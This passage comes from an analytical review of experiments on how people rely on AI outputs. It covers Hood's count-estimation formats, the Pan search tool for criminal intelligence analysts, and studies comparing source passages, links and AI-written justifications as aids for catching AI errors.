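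Dropout makes the result less certain. Sixteen analysts who saw the table dropped out, compared with 12 who saw the single number. The difference is not statistically significant, but people who struggled with the table may have been more likely to leave, and they may also have been worse at counting. If both groups had finished at the same rate, the table group would have had about four more people. If those four had been off by six cars on average, like the single-number group, the gap would have shrunk to about 1.8 cars, at the edge of statistical significance.

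Hood also had no group that counted without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the table improved on unaided counting or only did less harm than the single number.

### Did the analysts rely less on the AI?

Hood found no significant change in measured reliance, but distance from the AI's number is an ambiguous measure. Suppose again that there are 20 sedans and the AI's number is 26, and that two analysts both answer 18. They get the same reliance score even if one first counted 14 and then moved a third of the way towards the AI's number, while the other counted 18 and ignored the AI.

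*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement with an AI may only mean the person already thought the same. Measuring how far people move from their first answer avoids this problem, but Hood did not collect first answers.

Comparing Hood's two distances gives a rough idea of what happened. Suppose each answer is a mixture of the analyst's own count and the AI's number, with a weight of w on the AI. Because the AI's random errors have nothing to do with the analyst's,

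average squared error − average squared distance from the AI = (2w − 1) × variance of the AI's numbers

If analysts give the AI less than half the weight, their answers will tend to be closer to the truth than to the AI's numbers. With the simple format, the answers were about equally far from both (6.06 and 6.01 cars), which suggests a weight of around one half. With the detailed format, they were closer to the truth (3.94 against 5.01), which suggests a smaller weight. This comparison is rough because Hood's averages use plain rather than squared distances and both groups were small. Still, it suggests that analysts with the detailed format relied less on the AI. Hood's test could easily have missed this change because better counting also brings answers closer to the AI's number.

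### Effort or understanding

The gain seems to have come from analysts going back to the image and counting more carefully when they could not see an answer at a glance. Understanding the table is an unlikely explanation, because an analyst who read it perfectly would only arrive at the AI's best estimate, which the simple format showed directly. Hood also suggests that participants worked harder, though mainly when discussing the second experiment.

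Later studies support part of this explanation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people recruited online to answer logic questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs. The participants answered, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. For one group, the researchers deleted the last step of the model's calculation for the jars, so people had to work out its estimate themselves. These people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first answer, as those who saw the estimate.

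They also followed the advice less, whether it was good or bad. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, they resisted 43% of bad advice, compared with 15% in the group that saw the number, but took only 67% of good advice, compared with 91%. Their final estimates were no more accurate, possibly because they had already made their own estimates and spent the extra time reconstructing the AI's. Many of the beans were also hidden inside the jar, whereas Hood's analysts could spend any extra effort on cars they could see.

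Extra detail can have the opposite effect when the AI's answer stays on the screen. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. People who saw the separate verdicts followed the overall one more often when it was right (74.7% of the time, against 69.8%), but overruled it less often when it was wrong (35.8%, against 41.9%). This contrast with Hood's result fits the idea that the missing answer, rather than the added detail, made the difference in the car-counting task.

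The table could also have helped by making analysts doubt the AI, since its six estimates ranged from 4 to 26. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, however, seeing that the two separate verdicts conflicted did not change people's decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that disagreement within a panel of AIs can reduce reliance on the majority without necessarily making decisions more accurate. Doubt could therefore explain why analysts copied the AI less, but to be accurate they would still have had to count well themselves.

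The extra estimates may also have contained useful information. Four of the six in the sample are between 4 and 8, so an analyst might reasonably guess that the true count is in that range. Hood does not explain how the five unselected estimates were generated. If they were also centred on the true count, the detailed format gave analysts better evidence than the single number did.

The effort explanation is also uncertain because the printed sample highlights the lowest AIC and BIC values and the matching estimate. If the analysts saw the same highlighting, finding the AI's answer would have taken almost no effort. A cleaner experiment would include a group that saw the whole table with the AI's answer stated underneath. If that group did as well as the analysts who had to find the answer, the lack of a stated answer could not explain the result.

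### Letting people choose the format

For the second experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors at NGA and had them count the spelling and grammatical errors in four passages. Everyone learned about both formats beforehand. Half could then choose a format, and Hood assigned the other half to one at random.

| Group | Finished | Average error | Distance from the AI's number | Self-reported reliance (1 to 7) |
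|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, assigned | 14 | 4.83 | 3.95 | 2.72 |
| Detailed, assigned | 14 | 3.04 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| Simple, chosen | 38 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Detailed, chosen | 17 | 3.46 | 3.56 | 4.37 |

Among people without a choice, those assigned the detailed format again made fewer errors. Their answers were also closer to the truth than to the AI's number, while answers in the simple format were closer to the AI's number, as before. People who chose their format did nearly as well as those assigned the detailed one, whichever they chose. Hood concludes that letting people choose may matter more for accuracy than giving them more explanation. About two-thirds of the professionals given a choice took the simple format, the less transparent of the two.

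People who chose the simple format made far fewer errors than those assigned to it, even though both groups could see a single number to copy. Withholding the answer is therefore not the only way to get careful work. Hood suggests that people may have tried harder because they had some control, but the evidence for this is thin. Hood reports no difference in time spent, without giving figures. People can concentrate harder without taking longer, but the experiment did not measure concentration.

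Dropout is a much bigger problem here than in the first experiment. Of the 62 people with a choice, 55 finished (89%), compared with only 28 of the 62 without one (45%). Hood treats finishing as a measure of "task engagement" and counts this as a benefit of choice. It may well be one, but it also means that the error rates compare nearly everyone in one half of the experiment with a minority of the other. The comparison would understate the value of choice if the least motivated people quit, because the no-choice groups would look better than they should, and overstate it if the busiest and most skilled people quit.

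People without a choice also knew they had been refused another format, and some may have quit out of irritation. In the car-counting experiment, where nobody heard about an alternative, 63% finished. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but being refused a choice may have discouraged people as much as having one encouraged them.

### Felt reliance and measured reliance

Hood's results section contains two mistakes about the second experiment. First, it gives the same averages for both errors and self-reported reliance, 3.90 for the simple format and 3.30 for the detailed one. These cannot be the error averages, because the figures for the four groups give about 4.1 and 3.2. The conclusion that people with the detailed format made fewer errors still holds.

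The other mistake reverses a finding. In the results section, people report relying more on the AI with the simple format, but in the summary at the front of the monograph, they report relying more on it with the detailed one. The figures for the four groups support the summary, averaging 3.90 for the detailed format and 3.30 for the simple one. The group labels also seem right, because the average of 3.87 for people who chose the simple format, which Hood gives as 3.871, fits 31 people answering four questions each, and only 17 people chose the detailed format.

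With the detailed format, the imagery analysts said they relied less on the AI, although that difference narrowly missed significance, while the editors and business analysts said they relied on it more. Measured reliance did not change significantly in either experiment. The gap between reported and measured reliance was even wider with choice, which raised self-reported reliance from 3.08 to 4.12 on the seven-point scale but did not significantly change how close people's answers were to the AI's.

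Hood suggests the timing may be responsible, because people answered the questionnaire after the task and may have misremembered it. The questionnaire itself is probably part of the reason too, since only one of its four statements was about whether the person had relied on the AI. The others were about whether the AI was a reliable source, whether using its information was a good idea, and whether someone else would do well to rely on it. Those are closer to questions about trust, and people might well think better of a tool after choosing its settings. Hood's questions about disliking the AI do not settle this, because the monograph contradicts itself on whether the detailed format increased or reduced dislike.

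Self-reports are a limited guide to behaviour. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI tended to follow its advice more. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People's ratings of an AI can also conflict with how they use it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still followed its advice on 61% of the final questions.

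## A criminal intelligence search tool that described its own limits

The best experimental evidence that transparency can help analysts comes from Britain. In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) gave ten serving intelligence analysts a search tool called Pan and asked them to work out who probably owned a phone used in an illegal gun sale. Five of the analysts could also read short descriptions of how each search worked and what its limits were. Those five misunderstood the tool less and had fewer long pauses. The transcripts show analysts reading a description and changing their next search because of it, which is more direct evidence than READIT or the car-counting experiment produced. But the experiment was very small and could not establish whether the descriptions made anyone's conclusions more accurate.

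### How Pan answers a question

Pan takes questions in ordinary English about a database of people, phones, vehicles, organisations and events, and the connections between them. To build it, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2021) interviewed four analysts about past investigations and derived 658 questions that the analysts had needed to answer. *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* explains how they used these questions to train a program that assigns each new question to one of ten types. Each type triggers a fixed series of steps, which query the database and produce a short answer. Users can also see the relevant records as a graph, which shows entities with lines between them. Pan predates today's chatbots and is far less flexible than they are.

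Everyday words can mislead people about what Pan has searched for. If an analyst asks who is "linked" to a phone, Pan may look only for people who took part in recorded activity with it. It would then leave out the owner's partner, who lives at the same address and whom many analysts would consider linked.

Clicking on a lightbulb icon opens descriptions of the steps. They cover which names and terms Pan took from the question, what it searched for, and how far the search went. Hepenstal and colleagues left out a confidence figure because it had confused four experienced analysts in earlier interviews. Those analysts had seen sample answers marked 0.92, which was the program's confidence that it had matched the question to the right type, but they took the number to be about the data.

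### The gun sale

The ten analysts came from the police, the National Crime Agency (NCA), the military and the prison service. All had spent at least three years in jobs that involved tracing networks of people, phones and organisations. The researchers paired analysts with similar backgrounds and split each pair between the two groups. Both groups could see the graph, so the experiment compared an explanation of the data alone with the same explanation plus a description of the search.

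In the scenario, which the researchers based on a real investigation, someone had texted the phone of Dan Govey, a criminal linked to an organised crime group called DGX Bodywork, and offered to buy a gun. The analysts had to find the likely owner of the phone that sent the message. The best candidate was Paul Richards, who was linked to both that phone and DGX Bodywork, but the evidence was not conclusive.

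One analyst who worked without the descriptions still reasoned well. The analyst noticed that the sender's phone had been in contact with Susan Leech's phone six times, but only once with each of two others. Richards had been involved in a domestic incident with Leech, so the analyst suggested that the frequent contact might reflect a relationship between them, which would make Richards a plausible owner of the sender's phone.

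### "It is only looking for three"

When an analyst asked about "connections" between two entities, Pan searched for the shortest path between them and stopped after three steps. Suppose Richards owns a phone that has called another phone, whose owner works for DGX Bodywork. Each link counts as one step, so Richards is four steps from the company and Pan would find no path.

Analyst 4, who had the descriptions, asked Pan about connections between Richards and DGX Bodywork. Pan found no path, and the analyst assumed none existed. Ten seconds later, after looking at the description, the analyst said "but it is only looking for three" and decided to explore outwards from Richards instead. Catching this mistake mattered because a connection to DGX Bodywork was one of the main reasons to suspect Richards.

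The correction also carried over to later searches. When Pan found a path between DGX Bodywork and a metalworking firm, Analyst 4 recognised that it was only the shortest one, wanted to see the others, and suggested splitting the search into two questions.

Analyst 3, who did not have the descriptions, correctly guessed that "connections" included indirect links but assumed that Pan would return all of them. Hepenstal and colleagues report that this analyst formed a misinformed hypothesis that discounted a key suspect. Analyst 2, in the same group, assumed that one connection on the screen was the only one and dismissed Susan Leech as a "red herring", overlooking other connections between Richards and Govey.

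Other analysts who had the descriptions learned to phrase their questions better. One asked to replace the word "association", which produced only direct links, with "connection". Another realised that a search had covered only direct links and asked whether anything linked two people indirectly.

### What to do with an empty result

The graph helped analysts check what Pan had found. If Pan linked Leech to a phone, an analyst could open the record and see where the link came from. But when Pan found no path, there was no record to open. When it found one path, a second could be missing even if every item on the graph was correct. A justification that covers only the material behind the answer has the same weakness, even if it is a fluent one written by a modern AI.

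A rough calculation illustrates how much the three-step limit matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the database connects two entities, and that 60% of such connections are longer than three steps. If Pan finds no path, the chance that a longer one exists is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375

An analyst who thinks the search was exhaustive will put this chance at zero and move on. An analyst who knows about the limit will see that the chance is still more than one in three, and will know to look for a connection by searching three steps out from Richards and three steps out from DGX Bodywork. Anything that appears in both sets of results lies on a route of up to six steps between them.

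Pan described the limits of the search the analyst had just run, and the analyst could often get around them by asking a slightly different question. The note about the top twenty reports in the naval case would be useful in the same way, because the analyst could go straight to the other thirty. A general warning that results may be incomplete would be much less useful, because it applies equally to every answer and doesn't suggest a next step.

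Mistakes about coverage can also spread through an investigation. Analysts often use names from one answer in the next question, so if they wrongly rule somebody out early, they may never search for that person again.

Descriptions of search rules cannot reveal everything that is missing. If the police never recorded a phone call, Pan could not find it, however many steps it searched. In interviews after the exercise, analysts without the descriptions mostly asked about the data, including which police databases Pan used. Those with the descriptions asked more about the system's rules and what it might have missed. The descriptions may have prompted them to think about omissions, which would be a benefit, but an analyst needs to know about both the rules and the data.

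For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021) interviewed six defence analysts about memorable pieces of work. One made a similar point about data, explaining that you realise there is more information only if you know which databases to search. The researchers recommend that a system for predicting events should list its sources, its caveats and any missing information that could improve the prediction. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it in the interviews.

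### Five predictions

For the main analysis, the researchers classified the analysts' remarks by whether they showed understanding or misunderstanding, and whether they were about Pan or the case. They calculated how many of each kind the analysts made per ten minutes. They also counted "meaningful delays", gaps of more than three minutes between questions.

They used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The last column of the table shows the usual two-tailed p-values, which are double theirs.

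| Prediction for analysts with the descriptions | p, one-tailed | p, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| More understanding of Pan | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| Less misunderstanding of Pan | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Fewer long pauses | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| More understanding of the case | 0.485 | 0.970 |
| Less misunderstanding of the case | 0.364 | 0.728 |

A two-tailed test seems more appropriate because Hepenstal and colleagues cite earlier concerns that transparency could harm insight by giving people too much to think about. Under that test, the first result is no longer significant. The second and third hold up better, but only the second would remain significant, and only barely, after a strict correction for testing five predictions.

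Another problem with the first result is that analysts with the descriptions finished sooner. Someone who makes four correct remarks about Pan in 20 minutes scores 2 per ten minutes, while someone who makes the same four in 40 minutes scores 1. So part of the apparent gain in understanding could come from dividing by a shorter time. This can't explain the drop in misunderstanding, because finishing sooner would raise that rate too.

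The drop in misunderstanding also appears in the transcripts. All five analysts without the descriptions misunderstood how Pan worked at some point. Analysts in the other group did so twice, both times before looking at the descriptions, and corrected themselves afterwards. It is unsurprising that reading how a tool works helped analysts understand it, though this was not guaranteed.

The finding about pauses is based on few events. The counts in the 2021 and 2023 papers imply that the analysts asked about 144 questions, 132 of them within three minutes of the previous one, which leaves about a dozen long pauses. All the long pauses after the first six minutes came from the group without the descriptions, and the analysts' remarks during those pauses suggest that they were confused about what Pan had done. The two groups asked similar numbers of questions, so the faster group does not seem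 to have saved time by searching less.

### Understanding the case and solving it

The researchers defined understanding of the case narrowly, as correctly reading the information on the screen, so the last two rows of the table are not evidence that the descriptions failed to help analysts with the investigation itself. "Susan owns the phone" counted as understanding if the graph showed that she did. One analyst's statement that Leech had been in contact with Govey counted as misunderstanding because Pan had retrieved no such contact.

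Everyone had the same kind of graph, so there was little reason to expect a difference. Hepenstal and colleagues use the similarity to argue that the groups were about equally good at reading graphs, so the descriptions probably caused the other differences. That is reasonable, but with five people in each group, the test would reliably detect only a very large gap, of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. The groups could easily have differed in skill without the test detecting it.

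These measures could also miss the most serious mistakes. An analyst who read the graph perfectly but wrongly believed it was complete would be coded as misunderstanding Pan but not the case, even if that belief led them to rule out the right suspect.

The researchers report that all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported. This is a lenient standard, since Analyst 3 met it with a hypothesis they also call misinformed. They do not report how many analysts in each group named Richards, though that would have been an imperfect measure of accuracy because the scenario had no definite right answer. They conclude that transparency improved the analysts' reasoning and led to better-informed decisions. The examples support this for particular searches, but the researchers report no score for the final judgements.

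### Help from the researcher

The experiment took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the analysts watched Pan over a video call and told a researcher what to ask it. The researcher followed a script and, after each query, asked what the analysts were considering, whether they had concerns and what they wanted to do next. This setup kept the sessions consistent and stopped people from struggling with the interface, but the researcher's questions also gave both groups regular reminders to think about the results.

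According to the 2021 paper, Hepenstal and colleagues encouraged the group with the descriptions to inspect the steps, so the experiment tested the descriptions together with a prompt to read them. Without that prompt, an analyst working alone at the end of a shift might never click on the lightbulb. The researcher also knew which group each analyst was in, and whoever classified the remarks could probably have guessed, since only one group had descriptions to talk about.

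It is also unclear whether analysts need a separate display at all. Pan could have answered "no path within three steps", and nobody would have had to look for the limit. The researchers could also have explained the limit to everyone beforehand. Regular users might learn it by themselves, though Hepenstal and colleagues acknowledge that an hour was too short for that. A third group with better-worded answers would have helped to separate the value of knowing the limit from the value of the display.

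### Pan's successors

Hepenstal has since tested the idea again. According to the abstract of the doctoral thesis *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis* (Hepenstal, 2023), this further study "validated" the findings and indicated that the NCA might be able to use the system. The full thesis is under embargo until February 2028, so outside readers cannot yet check how large the study was or whether it measured accuracy.

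Dstl, where Hepenstal worked during this research, developed a related system called Crafty Amulet. In July 2022, Dstl commissioned software for studying trust and transparency in systems that keep learning from their users. The contract, *Crafty Amulet Transparency System Learning for Users and Developers*, specifies that analysts should be able to see the system's strengths, weaknesses and limits, but does not cover the studies themselves. Dstl's second contract that November, *Crafty Amulet Development and Exercise Support*, states that an earlier demonstration had involved no real users and that in the next phase people were to use the system in a live exercise, partly to evaluate its transparency.

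Amulet now uses large language models. The Police STAR Fund, which supported its development in 2024/25 alongside Counter Terrorism Policing, describes it as a layer between users and their data and tools. Amulet is supposed to make clear what each process does, how it works and its main limitations. The fund's summary covers software development and mentions planned experiments, but includes no results from users.

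The switch to language models makes a new test important. Each of Pan's descriptions belonged to a fixed piece of code, so the developers could write its three-step limit once and be confident that it was always true. A language model might choose different tools and search terms each time. Software can still record the searches it runs, but an analyst may then face dozens of limits instead of one or two. It is unclear whether they would notice the one that mattered.

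The closest recent study with analysts is about a different tool. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six NCA analysts who look for sexual offences committed by the same person. The analysts' tool ranks past crimes by the probability of a link to a new one and uses shading to show how much each of five features, such as distance or similarity of behaviour, contributed to the score. The analysts could also open a table that did not depend on the AI's predictions and compared the offenders' behaviour in detail.

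They used this table often, opening it 279 times over 16 sessions, though one analyst opened it only six times in three sessions. They also looked cases up in their other databases. Participants noticed that one of the tool's charts contained wrong data, and the researchers had to discard the results for that chart. This is a rare example of analysts catching a real error in an AI tool's display during a study, although Woodhams and colleagues do not explain how the participants spotted it.

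The study had no comparison group without explanations, so the analysts might have checked just as much without the shading. Woodhams and colleagues also do not report how many of the linked crimes the analysts found. The tool displayed only the 20 highest-ranked crimes, and the researchers made sure that each list contained at least one that was really linked. The study therefore could not test what analysts do when no linked crime is in the top 20.

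## Source documents and AI explanations as aids to checking

Pan described how it had searched. Most AI tools in use today instead help people check an answer by showing source material, giving a written explanation of why the answer is right, or both. A passage from an agent's report existed before the AI answered and would read the same if the answer were wrong, whereas the explanation is written to justify the answer, and a language model can write one for a wrong answer too. The two can look much alike on a screen, because each is a few lines of text beside the answer.

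In an Australian experiment from March 2026, people who saw passages from the source caught about twice as many of an AI's errors as people who saw AI-written justifications.

### Fifteen facts from three articles

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, recruited 162 members of the US public online to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, the AI had filled in five fields: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the fifteen answers as correct or incorrect. Their task was much like the first step in the naval case, where the analyst compares the summary's wording with the reports it cites.

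The researchers needed some wrong answers, but the model they used, GPT-OSS 20B, had got all fifteen right. They ran it again, telling it to give "plausible but incorrect answers", and edited the results to match the right answers in format and level of detail. One article was about protecting the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland by leaving out carrion for predators. In the wrong answers, the study took place in Alberta, Canada, and used drones instead of motion-activated cameras. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

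A button beside each answer opened a side panel, whose contents depended on the group. One group of 54 people got the full article, which they could search. Another 54 got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The last 54 got an explanation from GPT-OSS. Its prompt included the article and the answer, and ended with "Be clear and justify why this answer is appropriate." Some explanations identified a wrong answer as incorrect, and the researchers kept these unchanged.

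| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 | below 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 0.08 |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the supporting material (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.51 |
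| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.60 |
| Usefulness of the supporting material (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.006 |

A manager who looked only at time and accuracy would probably choose the explanations, because they cut the time by almost half compared with the full article and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

### How many errors got through

Overall accuracy hides the problem because most of the answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything still scored well. The errors they let through can be estimated from the table. Accepting a right answer raises both acceptance and accuracy, while accepting a wrong one raises acceptance and lowers accuracy. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

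share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

The explanation group missed (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%, of the wrong answers. It therefore caught only about 40%, compared with about 74% for people with the full article and 81% for people with passages. Irons and colleagues tested this difference directly and found that the explanation group was significantly worse at spotting errors than each of the other two groups.

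In a batch of 1,000 extracted facts, 300 of them wrong, people shown explanations would accept about 180 of the errors, people shown the full article 80, and people shown passages 60. But people shown passages would also reject about 110 of the 700 correct facts, compared with only 13 for people shown explanations. An analyst who rejects a true report of cancelled leave has also made a mistake, but may correct it by checking the source again.

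The participants' own impressions would not have warned them of the problem. They were as confident in their judgements with explanations as with the full article, and they rated the explanations the most useful of the three. They trusted the explanations no more than other participants trusted the passages, but their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers was more than a point higher on the seven-point scale. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more of the answers and inferred from this that the AI must be good. Trust and acceptance were correlated (0.57), but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so it is hard to say which came first.

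### An advocate introduced as a checker

Participants in the explanation group read that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was prompted to defend the answers. The instructions therefore gave participants a decent reason to rely on the explanations, just as an analyst might rely on a colleague's second opinion.

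The model sometimes objected to wrong answers even when prompted to justify them, so it would probably have objected to many more if asked a neutral question. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well people would do with an AI that was checking the answers. They apply better to a chatbot that gives an answer and then its reasons, which is how most people encounter AI explanations. Irons and colleagues do not report how many explanations argued against the answer. Those explanations must have made some errors easy to catch, so the ones that defended a wrong answer were probably more persuasive than the 40% figure suggests.

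The search for passages used the words of the AI's answer, so for "Alberta, Canada" it would favour any paragraph that mentioned Canada and might miss the one that named Scotland. A reader who finds nothing about the answer has to decide whether the AI was wrong or the search failed. Participants seem to have leaned towards rejecting answers, since they accepted 64.7% of them when 70% were right.

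This weakness may matter more in intelligence work than it did here. A tool that looks for passages resembling the judgement "an exercise is likely" will tend to find reports that mention exercises and miss the one about the hospital ship.

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers (the location and the technology) with complex ones that drew on several parts of the article (the threats, the main finding and the recommendations). For simple answers, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For complex answers, people with explanations accepted far more answers than the other groups and were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. People with passages were also less accurate than those with the full article, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis was exploratory and covered only nine complex fields across three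 articles, but it suggests that overreliance on explanations is worst for the sort of answer that appears in an intelligence summary.

### Links that people do not open

Irons and colleagues excluded any article for which a participant had used the side panel too little. For people given passages or explanations, that meant opening it for fewer than four of the five answers. This makes sense for comparing kinds of support, but it means the results describe people who looked at the support, which most people in other settings do not do.

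*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of many search pages. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several AI chat systems, reports that people clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time on every system, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

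People describe their own habits differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, and about 95% said they verify its answers some of the time. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks only one answer in fifty still checks some of the time.

A citation can make people trust an answer more even if they never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random, and people who checked them trusted the answers less. Those who did not check took the presence of a citation as a sign of quality, although good and bad answers can both have one.

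The best separation of links from explanations comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with an AI's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. These are the results when the AI was wrong:

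| What came with the wrong answer | People who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Links | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% |

Links to sources cut agreement with wrong AI answers by ten percentage points, but most of that benefit disappeared when the AI also gave an explanation. The improvement is surprising because 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered 37% of the questions correctly if they clicked a link, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't click. Part of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Even after clicking, people got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

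### Evidence in the same window

Opening a link means leaving the page, finding the relevant lines and coming back. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that removed most of that effort. In the study, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight real claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong, and each came with two boxes that opened the documents behind it. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and a certainty figure. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

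All but three people opened at least one document, and about 64% opened both documents for all eight claims. But the explanations replaced some of this reading. Among people without a real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

Reading less did not clearly lead to worse decisions. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and the overall differences between groups were not significant. One possible reason is that these explanations quoted the documents. For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, the explanation of the verdict quoted a line saying that a windmill at a good site could repay that energy in three years or less. A reader can look for those words in the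 document and see whether the AI left out the rest of the sentence. Checking a fluent paragraph in the AI's own words is harder. Warren and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, but they did not compare explanations with and without quotations.

When asked what they had based their decisions on, participants named the evidence in 67.8% of cases and the AI's explanation in 51.8%. This comparison slightly understates the use of explanations, because a third of the participants had no real explanation to name. Among those who saw an explanation of the verdict, the figures were 71% for evidence and 61% for explanations, still a significant difference. Among those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty, they were 65% and 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without it.

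Other features of the task probably made checking look easier than it is at work. Participants who chose "do more research" did not have to do any, whereas an analyst with a minister waiting would have to find the time. Each claim also came with only two short documents. In an early trial, people judged whether claims were true, with no time limit, and they tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to get people to engage with the AI. Reading the evidence oneself works well with two short documents, but it is hardly practical with fifty reports, let alone thousands.

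Warren and colleagues also withheld the names of the sources, to keep people's prejudices out of the results, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants disliked this and tried to guess where the documents came from. Some treated statistics as a sign of a good source, but somebody planting a false report can easily include precise numbers. An analyst could not set aside the question of where evidence came from, because ICD 203 requires attention to a source's access and motives. An intelligence tool would need to show, alongside the passage, who supplied the information and how they knew it.

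People outside the profession want something similar. In the eight interviews that preceded the survey of AI users, participants tended to prefer excerpts to links alone, because an excerpt showed exactly which part of the source the AI had used. They also wanted the excerpt to open beside the answer rather than in a pop-up.

### A fact-checker that showed every step

An AI can show the steps it took instead of giving a paragraph of reasons, so that people can find the step where it went wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system that splits a claim into three smaller ones, finds Wikipedia documents on each, judges each true or false and combines the results. For a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the system checked separately whether the agreement is a treaty, whether its purpose was to extend the multilateral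 trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The system used GPT-3.5, and the data are from January 2024, so its errors may not resemble those of current models.

The 233 participants judged ten claims, of which the AI got seven right. Every participant had the documents and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which they could then adopt or reject. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and a second also saw the three steps and the AI's answer to each. A third group worked through the steps themselves before seeing the AI's answers. The fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

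He and colleagues give results for each claim, and averaging them separately for right and wrong verdicts gives this picture:

| Group | All ten claims | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Verdict and steps | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Own work on each step first | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Own work, plus rating the documents | 62% | 74% | 32% |

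Seeing the AI's reasoning steps made people worse at rejecting wrong verdicts and no better at accepting right ones. The clearest evidence comes from people who had read the documents and reached the right answer before learning that the AI disagreed. They kept their answer 73% of the time when they saw only the AI's verdict, but 47% of the time when they also saw its steps. Although they had already understood the evidence, an orderly argument for the wrong answer was often enough to change their minds.

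He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can beat the simpler procedure when the AI's advice is misleading. The averages give this little support, since both groups got 34% of the claims with misleading advice right. People who worked through the steps did better on two of these three claims and much worse on the third. A fairer summary is that working through the steps protected people from the harm of seeing the AI's steps, but also made them reject more of its correct verdicts. This is tentative because the AI gave only three wrong verdicts.

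The people who rated the documents found the task more mentally demanding and had the lowest accuracy of any group, although the rating was meant to make them read the evidence more carefully. They may just have been tired or fed up, because they had the most to do for the same basic payment. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw an AI's explanation recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also agreed more often with its right answers. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. An analyst cannot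 check a claim that a ship was loading fuel on Tuesday from the explanation alone. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how much justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and concludes that improving justifications requires suitable information from outside the model.

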